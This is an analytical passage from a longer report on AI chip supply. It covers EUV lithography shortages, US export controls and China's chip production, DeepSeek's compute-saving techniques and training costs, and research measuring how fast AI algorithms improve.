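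TSMC had sounded much calmer on 16 July, the day after ASML announced its expansion plans. Huang said that "we do not foresee any bottlenecks to our capacity expansion plans", explaining that TSMC works with its tool suppliers well in advance.

These statements are compatible because Huang was talking about one company's plans, which fall well short of what TSMC's customers want, while Fouquet was talking three months later about demand from all chipmakers. A large customer that orders early can get all the machines it has planned for while others go without. For N3, TSMC also runs short of cleanroom space before it runs short of machines.

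The shortage is more likely to hurt companies that order late or suddenly want more machines. Chipmaking equipment typically takes 18 months to two years to arrive, according to The Korea Times, so a machine ordered in October 2026 would come between April and October 2028. Samsung plans to open its first fab in Yongin, South Korea, in 2029 and still has time to order. Musk's Terafab, which aims for volume production in the second half of 2028, has very little time left. If TSMC decided to expand faster than planned, it would face the same wait.

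ASML also benefits from talk of shortages, which encourages customers to order early and accept higher prices, and it expects to raise prices in 2027 and 2028. But it is also asking for painful deposits and turning away orders for later years, which it would be less likely to do if the scarcity weren't real. The larger doubt is whether demand will hold up. Janardan Menon, an analyst at the bank Jefferies, told Khaleej Times that investors were sceptical of the very high expectations for 2028 and 2029, and that trouble in financing AI or powering data centres could hurt ASML. If those problems cut orders, chipmakers may have enough machines.

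### Skilled people as the limit

In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude that manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to bring the world's cumulative compute above 10³⁶ FLOP by 2034. They derive this ceiling from shortages of skilled people, which fits Patel's account of Zeiss. They think it makes some scenarios of very powerful AI in the near future less likely, although chip production could still grow a great deal.

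The ceiling is extremely high compared with Patel's. SemiAnalysis's figures imply six to seven Rubin chips per 3-nanometre wafer, so 55,000 wafers make about 360,000 chips. Patel puts the speed of each at about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Two hundred gigawatts of them, running at full speed for a year, would do

200 × 360,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 10³¹ FLOP

If cumulative compute means all the operations that the world's chips could have done by 2034, those Rubins would need about 90,000 years to reach 10³⁶. Chips a hundred times as fast would still need 900 years. The ceiling that Negele and colleagues set for 2034 therefore places almost no restriction on chipmakers this decade, because the supply of EUV machines would stop growth long before then, even if it were several times Patel's estimate.

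### What the limit would do to growth

If AI gets half of the machines in 2030, they will be enough to make 108 gigawatts of chips a year. That is more than five times the 20 gigawatts that Patel expected in America in 2026, which implies growth of about 50 percent a year, or less if the 2026 figure included other countries. The total computing power of AI chips has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. To keep up that pace, each gigawatt would have to deliver about 1.6 times as much computation every year.

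New chip designs may not achieve this. Patel says Nvidia triples or quadruples a chip's performance every two years, which is 1.7 to 2 times a year. But newer chips also draw more electricity, so performance per gigawatt grows more slowly. Part of the gain also comes from using less precise numbers, and precision can't be reduced forever. Unless lithography machines get much faster or well over half of them are used for AI chips, the total supply of compute will probably grow more slowly towards 2030 than it does now.

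The slowdown may take longer to affect the largest training runs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), limits on chip production are significant but unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030, if investment continues. One reason is that a single company can buy a bigger share of the world's chips, though this leaves fewer for other laboratories and paying customers. This is compatible with Patel's estimate, which concerns the total supply.

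## China's restricted chips and the DeepSeek models

Chinese companies compete for scarce wafers, memory and packaging like other chip buyers, but they also need permission to buy advanced AI chips, because the United States has restricted sales to China since October 2022. Chinese developers have still released models not far behind the American ones, and the best known come from DeepSeek. Their record is some of the best evidence on how far ingenuity can make up for a shortage of chips, but it is hard to interpret because much of their work ran on foreign hardware.

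### What the United States withholds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, introduced controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Between the two rules, Nvidia sold the H800 in China, a version of the H100 with slower links to other chips. BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines come from the Netherlands, whose government has never let ASML ship one to China.

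BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory, does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The B200's is about 36,000. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, replaced a presumption that licences would be refused with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify for this review, but the B200 does not.

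The exporter has to certify that sales to China won't delay any American order or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what American customers have received, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples. The US government takes a 25 percent payment, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The condition on foundry capacity is hard to meet in a shortage. TSMC makes the H200 on its 5-nanometre family of processes and is converting some of those lines to N3, so almost any wafer for China could have gone to another customer.

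Few of these chips have arrived. Reuters reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had received approval to buy more than 400,000 H200s, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. But in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips still weren't moving in September. American paperwork may not be the main obstacle, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* describes Kessler pressing his staff to approve sales faster, and Chinese regulators had discouraged companies from buying an earlier Nvidia chip, the H20, in 2025.

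### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could still use one over the internet. The 2023 revision required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't expressly mention data centres that rent out computing time. Demand moved to China's neighbours. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips.

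BIS closed much of this route in November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, at one data centre or several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 750 H100s or H200s. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer belongs to an American company.

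The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips (Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*). If the rule stopped both and nothing replaced them, China would lose almost 40 percent of the compute in that forecast. If Chinese compute grows 2.5-fold a year, like the world's, this loss would set it back by about six months.

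The actual loss will probably be smaller. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users, and the same chips can train language models. The size of the loss depends heavily on enforcement, which BIS has made more contentious by asserting that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable.

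The policy also may not stay this strict. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, President Trump suggested in the week of the new rule that Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

### Making 7-nanometre chips without EUV

China's other option is to make its own accelerators. Huawei designs the Ascend series, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes them on a 7-nanometre process without EUV. The difficulty comes from the wavelength of the light. A lithography machine can't print lines closer together than

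smallest spacing = 0.5 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a range of angles the lens gathers light from. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35, so their limit is about 71 nanometres from one line to the next. For a standard EUV machine, with 13.5 nanometres and 0.33, it is about 20. The finest wiring of a 7-nanometre chip has lines about 40 nanometres apart, which EUV can print in one exposure and DUV can't.

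Chipmakers get around this limit by turning each printed line into two. They print lines 80 nanometres apart, cover them with a thin coating, and etch the coating away everywhere except on the sides of the lines. They then remove the original lines, and the remaining coating forms twice as many lines at half the spacing. Repeating the procedure halves the spacing again. Further exposures cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap, and each exposure must line up with the existing pattern.

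All this takes up machines, materials and weeks of production time, and each step is another chance to ruin a die. If a process had 100 extra steps and each spared 99.9 percent of the dies, 90 percent would survive them. At 99.5 percent per step, only 61 percent would. (Both rates are invented.)

TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018 without EUV and sold them in large volumes, so the lack of EUV doesn't by itself mean that SMIC's yields must be poor. But SMIC has less experience and can't freely buy the best tools for the other steps, and AI accelerators need much larger dies than the phone chips TSMC began with. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield for Huawei's AI chips had risen to about 40 percent from 20 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI considers 60 percent most likely for the B200's dies. With the same number of dies per wafer, a 40 percent yield would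 produce a third fewer good dies than a 60 percent yield.

SMIC also depends on ASML, even though it can't have the company's best machines. All of China's 7- and 14-nanometre capacity uses ASML's DUV machines, according to Patel. He is sure that China will make its own DUV machines by 2030 and guesses, calling it a shot in the dark, that it could build about 100 a year. By comparison, ASML planned to make around 130 of its most advanced DUV machines in 2026.

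China will take longer to develop EUV lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generates EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government was aiming for chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Patel also expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030, though not many. ASML took five to seven years to go from a working laboratory machine to mass production in a fab. If Chinese engineers take as long, EUV won't add much to China's chip output until about 2035.

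### Huawei's output and its memory

The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, averaged several estimates of Huawei's AI chip production in 2026 and got the equivalent of 390,000 H200s, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China*. In raw arithmetic performance, that is about a fifth of the Google TPU capacity that Broadcom shipped in a single quarter of 2026. It is also slightly less than the number of H200s that the three Chinese internet companies had approval to buy. If all those H200s were delivered, they would double a year's domestic supply.

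According to the same analysis, Huawei's Ascend 910C has 60 percent of the performance of an H100, and Huawei won't have a chip close to the H200 until the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027. At 60 percent each, 650,000 Ascend 910Cs would match 390,000 H200s.

Even these numbers may overstate what SMIC can make, because many of the dies in the 910C are believed to come from TSMC, which made them for a customer that passed them on to Huawei. A stock of dies can only be used once, so sales of the 910C are a poor guide to what China can produce year after year. The November rule is meant to prevent similar transfers by giving foundries and packaging firms fewer ways to clear a chip whose designer is in a country subject to licence requirements.

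Memory may be the tighter limit. Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, and Huawei relied on a stockpile of foreign stacks after the December 2024 rule cut off new ones. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. That would be enough for 250,000 910Cs, equivalent in computing power to about 150,000 H200s and less than half of the output estimate. Memory for the rest would have to come from the stockpile or from Huawei's own design, which the company announced for its next chips.

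### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of a Chinese hedge fund, owns DeepSeek. He said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In December 2024 the company released DeepSeek-V3, trained on 2,048 H800 chips. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed about as well as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

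V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. Most of its layers use a design called a mixture of experts, with 256 small networks, the experts, plus one that every token passes through. For each token, a router scores every expert, the eight with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their results, weighted by score. The router in such a design tends to send too many tokens to a few experts, which overloads their chips and leaves others idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek added a small correction to each expert's score. The training software lowers the correction when an expert gets too many tokens and raises it when the expert gets too few.

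With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the standard approximation gives

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A model that used all 671 billion parameters on every token would have needed 18 times as much arithmetic as V3. But the chips have to hold all of V3's experts, because the next token may need any of them. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, more than eight H800s can store. A mixture of experts saves arithmetic but uses more memory, which is a difficult tradeoff for China because it is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

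DeepSeek recovered some of that memory with a technique called multi-head latent attention, which shrinks the key-value cache. V3 has 128 attention heads in each layer, so storing a key and a value of 128 numbers for each head would take 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. Instead, the model uses a compression learned during training to reduce them to a single list of 512 numbers, and adds 64 more to record the token's position. It can compare a new token with earlier ones using the compressed list directly, because the expansion step can be folded into another multiplication. The cache takes about 70 kilobytes per token at 16 bits per number, less than a quarter of what the much smaller Llama-3.1-70B needs.

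The third saving came from 8-bit numbers. The H800 does arithmetic on them twice as fast as on 16-bit numbers. But an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, and one very large entry in a list can force all the others to be rounded to almost zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in groups of 128, so that an outlier reduced the precision of only its own group, and added up the products at higher precision. It kept the most sensitive parts of the model at 16 or 32 bits. In trials on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with 16-bit training.

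Experts on different chips have to exchange data constantly, and Nvidia had slowed the H800's links between chips to satisfy the 2022 export-control rule. In response, DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four servers, set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication, and scheduled the work so that data travelled while the other units calculated.

### Whether the $5.6 million was real

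DeepSeek's technical report gives the chip-hours for each stage of training and prices them at $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

The chip-hours DeepSeek claims for pre-training V3 are consistent with the amount of computation involved. Spreading 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 2.664 million chip-hours gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip, or 35 percent of the H800's peak on 16-bit numbers. That is at the very top of the range Denain and Wu assume for training runs, but much of V3's training used 8-bit arithmetic, for which the peak is twice as high, so DeepSeek would not have needed unusual efficiency. Pre-training would have taken 54 days on 2,048 chips. There is no need to suppose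 that DeepSeek used a larger, secret cluster for this run.

DeepSeek's published figures for V3 cover only the final training run. DeepSeek said the cost total left out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also excluded salaries and used a rental price for chips that DeepSeek owned. Denain and Wu found that final runs took between 9.6 and 22.6 percent of research compute spending at three other companies. If DeepSeek was similar, the research behind V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million in compute. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent fund had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including the H800s and H20s made for China, and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed these estimates.

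V3's final training run still used much less compute than GPT-4o's, which Epoch AI estimates took 3 to 15 times as much. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the round number used earlier for illustration, the seven months between the two models would explain less than a factor of two. Some of the remaining difference may come from error in the GPT-4o estimate, or from ways in which GPT-4o was better that benchmarks missed. DeepSeek also had the advantage of coming second, since a follower knows what is possible and can skip many failed experiments.

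### R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. The company had first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, purely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. This comparison removed the need for the second large network that common earlier methods trained to judge how well an answer was going. During training, R1-Zero's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

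DeepSeek later put the cost of this stage at $294,000, or about 147,000 chip-hours. That is 5 percent of the cost of training V3, which the figure does not include.

On 27 January, a week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, erasing nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. Investors reasoned that if a Chinese laboratory could match OpenAI for a few million dollars, the American companies had ordered far more chips than they needed.

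Investors reacted more strongly than the news justified. DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure a month earlier, and investors had ignored it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that week that V3 was roughly in line with the existing decline in costs. He said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older and in his view better model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and supports export controls, so he had reasons to play down V3. But he compared one final training run with another, which was fairer than comparing one final run with an industry's whole budget, as investors had done.

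The investors' argument also assumed that laboratories would use the saving to buy fewer chips. Since then, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, and packaging, memory and N3 wafers have all run short. V3's methods, which DeepSeek published for everyone to copy, therefore didn't free enough chips to end the shortage. The growth in sales doesn't prove that efficiency raised demand (the rebound effect), because demand might have grown even faster without the efficiency gains.

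### What DeepSeek did next

DeepSeek kept looking for ways to use less compute. An experimental version of V3.2, released in September 2025, added sparse attention. A small component that needs little compute scores all the earlier tokens for relevance, and the main model then processes only the 2,048 with the highest scores. Processing a long text takes much less compute as a result, although the component still has to score every token.

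DeepSeek had less success in replacing Nvidia's chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei engineers on site, and gone back to Nvidia for training while using Ascends for inference. Training is harder than inference to move to new hardware because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and one fault can stop them all.

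When DeepSeek released the final V3.2 in December 2025, it admitted that the model knew less about the world than the leading American ones and attributed this to using less training compute. It said it planned to close the gap by scaling up pre-training. By its own account, better methods had helped it greatly over two years of notable efficiency gains, but it still needed more chips. V4 and V4.1 followed in 2026.

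### What the lag can and can't measure

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Patel said in March that Chinese models had recently been as competitive as ever, but that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had widened the gap a little. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, so their lag has largely been the same as that of open models.

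At the illustrative rate of 15-fold growth in effective compute a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to about a fivefold difference. That lag seems short after three years of controls, but the controls didn't withhold all the chips, and some of what Chinese developers achieved relied on work done with American chips.

V3 and R1 both ran on Nvidia hardware that was legal to import when DeepSeek bought it. They show what good engineers can do with a few thousand slightly weakened chips, but provide almost no evidence about training on Chinese ones. Smuggling adds an uncertain amount to China's supply. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* describes allegations that intermediaries sent Nvidia-powered servers worth $2.5 billion to China. At $32,000 a chip, that would be at most 78,000 B200s, assuming the chips made up the servers' entire value. In total processing performance (TPP), that many chips would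 equal nearly half of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, so one such operation could add substantially to China's supply.

Rented compute is even harder to detect from a model's results. The November rule allows serious work below its threshold. About 750 H200s could repeat V3's entire training run in roughly five months, if they ran as efficiently as DeepSeek's H800s. A laboratory would need a licence or another source of compute to train a much larger model or run many experiments at once.

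Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. DeepSeek took a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba and trained one copy by reinforcement learning and another on 800,000 examples, most of them R1's reasoning. The distilled copy scored 72.6 percent on the mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent for the other, and took far less compute to train.

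American companies say that Chinese laboratories have done the same to them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed only about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek. That is very little text compared with the trillions of tokens used in pre-training, but so were R1's 800,000 examples. The accusation comes from a competitor that wants stricter controls, and it doesn't establish how much the exchanges improved any model. If they helped substantially, the seven-month lag understates how far behind the chip limit would leave a country that had to work alone.

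Other factors suggest that export controls caused less of the lag. Chinese laboratories might have trailed by some months even with unlimited chips, since OpenAI and Google started earlier and American companies spend much more. How much of the lag the controls caused is a matter of judgement, because no one can observe how China would have done without them.

A shortage of chips hurts most in serving customers, which a comparison of the best models also leaves out. A laboratory can concentrate its chips on one good model and then have too few left to serve customers. Patel estimated in March that Anthropic's revenue, then about $20 billion a year, depended on about $50 billion of capital expenditure by the companies that house its compute. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 10 gigawatts each by the end of 2027. By his figures, Huawei's estimated output for all of 2026 would match about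 a fifth of a gigawatt of Rubin chips.

Patel thinks this difference will start to show in the models too. Companies increasingly sell finished work and hide the reasoning behind it, which leaves less to distil, and revenue from today's models pays for the next round of data centres. He expects the lag to grow if AI keeps earning high returns over the next few years. If returns disappoint, the American companies will have built too much, and China will have time to complete its own supply chain. He sees no reason why it couldn't then catch up, or even produce more chips than the West and its allies, by the mid-2030s.

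## Measuring how fast algorithms improve

DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as GPT-4o with perhaps a third of the compute or less, but a single pair of models can't show how fast methods improve in general. Researchers have tried to measure this in two ways. Some retrain old and new methods until they reach the same result, then compare how many operations each one needed. Others fit a statistical model to developers' published results. Retraining shows what caused a gain, but outside researchers can usually afford it only for small models. Published results cover large models too, but developers improved their methods and data while increasing their budgets, so the causes are hard to separate. Estimates range from 1.3-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things.

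### Image recognition

An early estimate came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020) rebuilt popular open-source networks from the years after 2012 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012 at labelling photographs from a collection called ImageNet. By 2019 the amount had fallen 44-fold, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). That is a factor of 1.7 a year, or a halving about every 15 months.

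Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) instead fitted a statistical model to published results in image recognition. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months, which is a 2.5-fold improvement a year. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives an 80 percent interval for this rate equivalent to 1.8- to 6-fold a year. Over seven years, 2.5-fold a year compounds to about 600-fold, compared with Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold. One possible reason for the difference is that Hernandez and Brown held the target at AlexNet's modest accuracy, while Erdil and Besiroglu also used results from much better networks.

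### Making parameters and data count for more each year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the statistical approach to language models. They began with a scaling law in which a model's loss has two main sources, too few parameters (N) and too little training data (D). Then they let each parameter and each token count for more as time passes:

L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(n × t) and D_eff = D × e^(d × t)

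Here t is the number of years since a reference year, and n and d are the yearly rates of improvement. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The original law has one more term, for the part of the loss that no model can remove. The data were too noisy to estimate this term, and leaving it out hardly changed the result.

Since training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. Suppose, using invented numbers, that effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data every 12. After two years, effective parameters have doubled and effective data has quadrupled, so effective compute is eight times as large. That is three doublings in 24 months, or one every eight months.

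The fit used about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Each had a known publication date, size and amount of training data, as well as a score for how well it predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older text collection. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared about 90 versions of their equations by hiding one result at a time and predicting it from the rest. The version they chose explained about 91 percent of the variation in the hidden results.

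They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The table applies this to the earlier example of a 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP training run and gives the compute that would produce an equally good model three years later.

| Halving time | Saving after three years | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 147-fold | 4 × 10²² FLOP |
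| 8 months | 23-fold | 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 14 months | 6-fold | 10²⁴ FLOP |

Even the slowest of these rates gives a substantial saving, but the true uncertainty is wider than the interval suggests. Anson Ho, the lead author, discusses a serious criticism of the study in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The equations assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. If small models tend to enter the dataset only when their methods are unusually good, they will perform nearly as well as large ones, and the fit will underestimate the effect of compute and overestimate the effect of time. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the error goes the other way. Parker Whitfill, who raised the problem, argued that the growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the study found. Ho calls this "potentially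 quite a devastating rebuttal" and now gives an interval of 1.5- to 64-fold a year, based on updated data.

The equations also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested some versions without this assumption. These predicted the hidden results almost as well, so the data couldn't show whether the assumption is correct.

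### Retraining a decade of methods

Earlier work implied that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) retrained models using old and new methods to find the innovations behind this gain.

Researchers started with a small modern Transformer and changed one part at a time, measuring how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. They varied how the model records word order, how it rescales numbers between layers, and the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters during training), among other parts. Most changes saved less than half of the compute. Changing the schedule for the size of the adjustments made almost no difference.

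The savings also overlapped. The individual gains multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the design that most language models used before the Transformer. When Gundlach and colleagues combined all the changes in one model, they measured a 7.9-fold improvement. Published estimates for three things they didn't test (mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens) would raise the total to about 76-fold, which still leaves a gap of almost 300-fold.

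They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and about 20 million for the LSTM. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, whereas a Transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. The fitted curves were

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

where 1.9 is the loss that no model could remove. The exponents matter most here. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage widens. If a developer gives the Transformer ten times as much compute, an LSTM needs about 24 times as much to keep up (10 to the power of 0.093 ÷ 0.067). The gap between them therefore more than doubles with each tenfold increase.

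Most other innovations showed no such pattern. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four changes that developers had made to the Transformer since 2017, the exponent moved only from 0.093 to 0.089. Two optimisers also scaled almost identically.

The second gain that depended on scale came from dividing compute differently between parameters and data. The scaling laws of 2020 favored larger models over more data. With 100 times as much compute, a developer following them would have used about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much data. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study of 2022 recommended increasing both by about the same factor, which here would be ten. The older advice wasted little compute at the small model sizes where it was tested, but it became more wasteful as models grew.

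Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the budget of a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better division between parameters and data | 3.7-fold |
| Gains that are the same at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two changes account for 88 percent of the total gain, measured in doublings. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the innovations together produced only about a 20-fold gain.

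The 20-fold figure is much more reliable than the 3,360-fold one. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's review, so the larger figure has to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the exponents by a quarter in either direction, while holding the result measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, and better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. Even so, the two changes that depend on scale account for the largest share of the gain across these tests.

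### Gains that appear only when compute grows

These results imply that the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the training budget. Between 2012 and 2023, someone training models at 10¹⁶ FLOP gained about 1.3-fold a year from better methods, while someone whose budget rose along with those of notable models gained about 2.1-fold a year from the same innovations. The first rate is slower than Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance about every two years, which works out to about 1.4-fold a year.

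The measured rate of progress depends just as much on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a laboratory trained the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer each year, with more compute each time but no improvement in method, its efficiency would appear to rise 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM. This happens because the LSTM falls further behind as scale increases. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the laboratory's model would be twice as efficient every year, so it would show no progress.

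Part of the algorithmic progress that the statistical studies measured therefore came from the growth of compute, which made one or two old inventions more valuable. Compute use by notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year over this period. If that growth had stopped, measured efficiency would have risen more slowly even if researchers had kept finding new ideas at the same rate.

A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could still exceed 1.3-fold, because its training runs would already be enormous and a new design with a better exponent would help immediately. Such a design is hard to find, because a method that will be very valuable at large scale may look unremarkable in a small test. The reverse also happens. Epoch AI's review quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Epoch AI's *How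 fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and small tests by a team at the University of Chicago, who concluded that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If so, the need for compute would also limit how much AI systems could speed up the search.

### Better data in the figures for better algorithms

Most of these studies count any saving in compute as algorithmic progress, even if it came from better training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most of this progress. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but now they filter heavily, choose the mix of sources carefully and use text written by other models.

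Ho finds the argument plausible. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, V3 would be about a million times as efficient. But both are Transformers, and to Ho the changes in V3's design alone seem too small to explain a gain that large.

In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis) and a co-author tested the idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). They took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The text ranged from pages recommended by Reddit users to a huge web collection filtered by a trained classifier. Patel and Han couldn't compare the models by loss, because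 some text is easier to predict, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text improved efficiency 12-fold and the newer recipes 3.7-fold, which multiply to 44-fold. But a comparison of the 2019 recipe and text with the 2025 recipe and text showed a yearly gain of 1.57-fold, or only about 15-fold over six years. The gains overlapped, much as the separate changes did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

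The rate of 1.57-fold is well below the threefold rate that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found, and Patel and Han give several reasons. Their models were too small to benefit from some of the improvements. They didn't test better ways of splitting text into tokens, and different data might have done better on coding or mathematics benchmarks. They also say that much of the work on model design was meant to stop large training runs from failing. Such work lets a laboratory use more chips but saves no compute in a small test.

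The large share of progress attributed to data may not hold at the frontier either. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, but a large model needs so much text that strict filtering would mean training it on the same pages many times. The stock of web pages to filter also grows slowly. This source of progress will weaken unless text written by models can extend that stock, which Patel and Han did not test.

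In August 2025, Millidge saw signs that algorithms were contributing more than they had between 2022 and 2024. Reinforcement learning had begun to work, and a new optimiser called Muon was becoming more popular. But he thinks the success of reinforcement learning was partly due to data, because better training had made models good enough to earn some rewards from the start.

### Frontier progress and catching up

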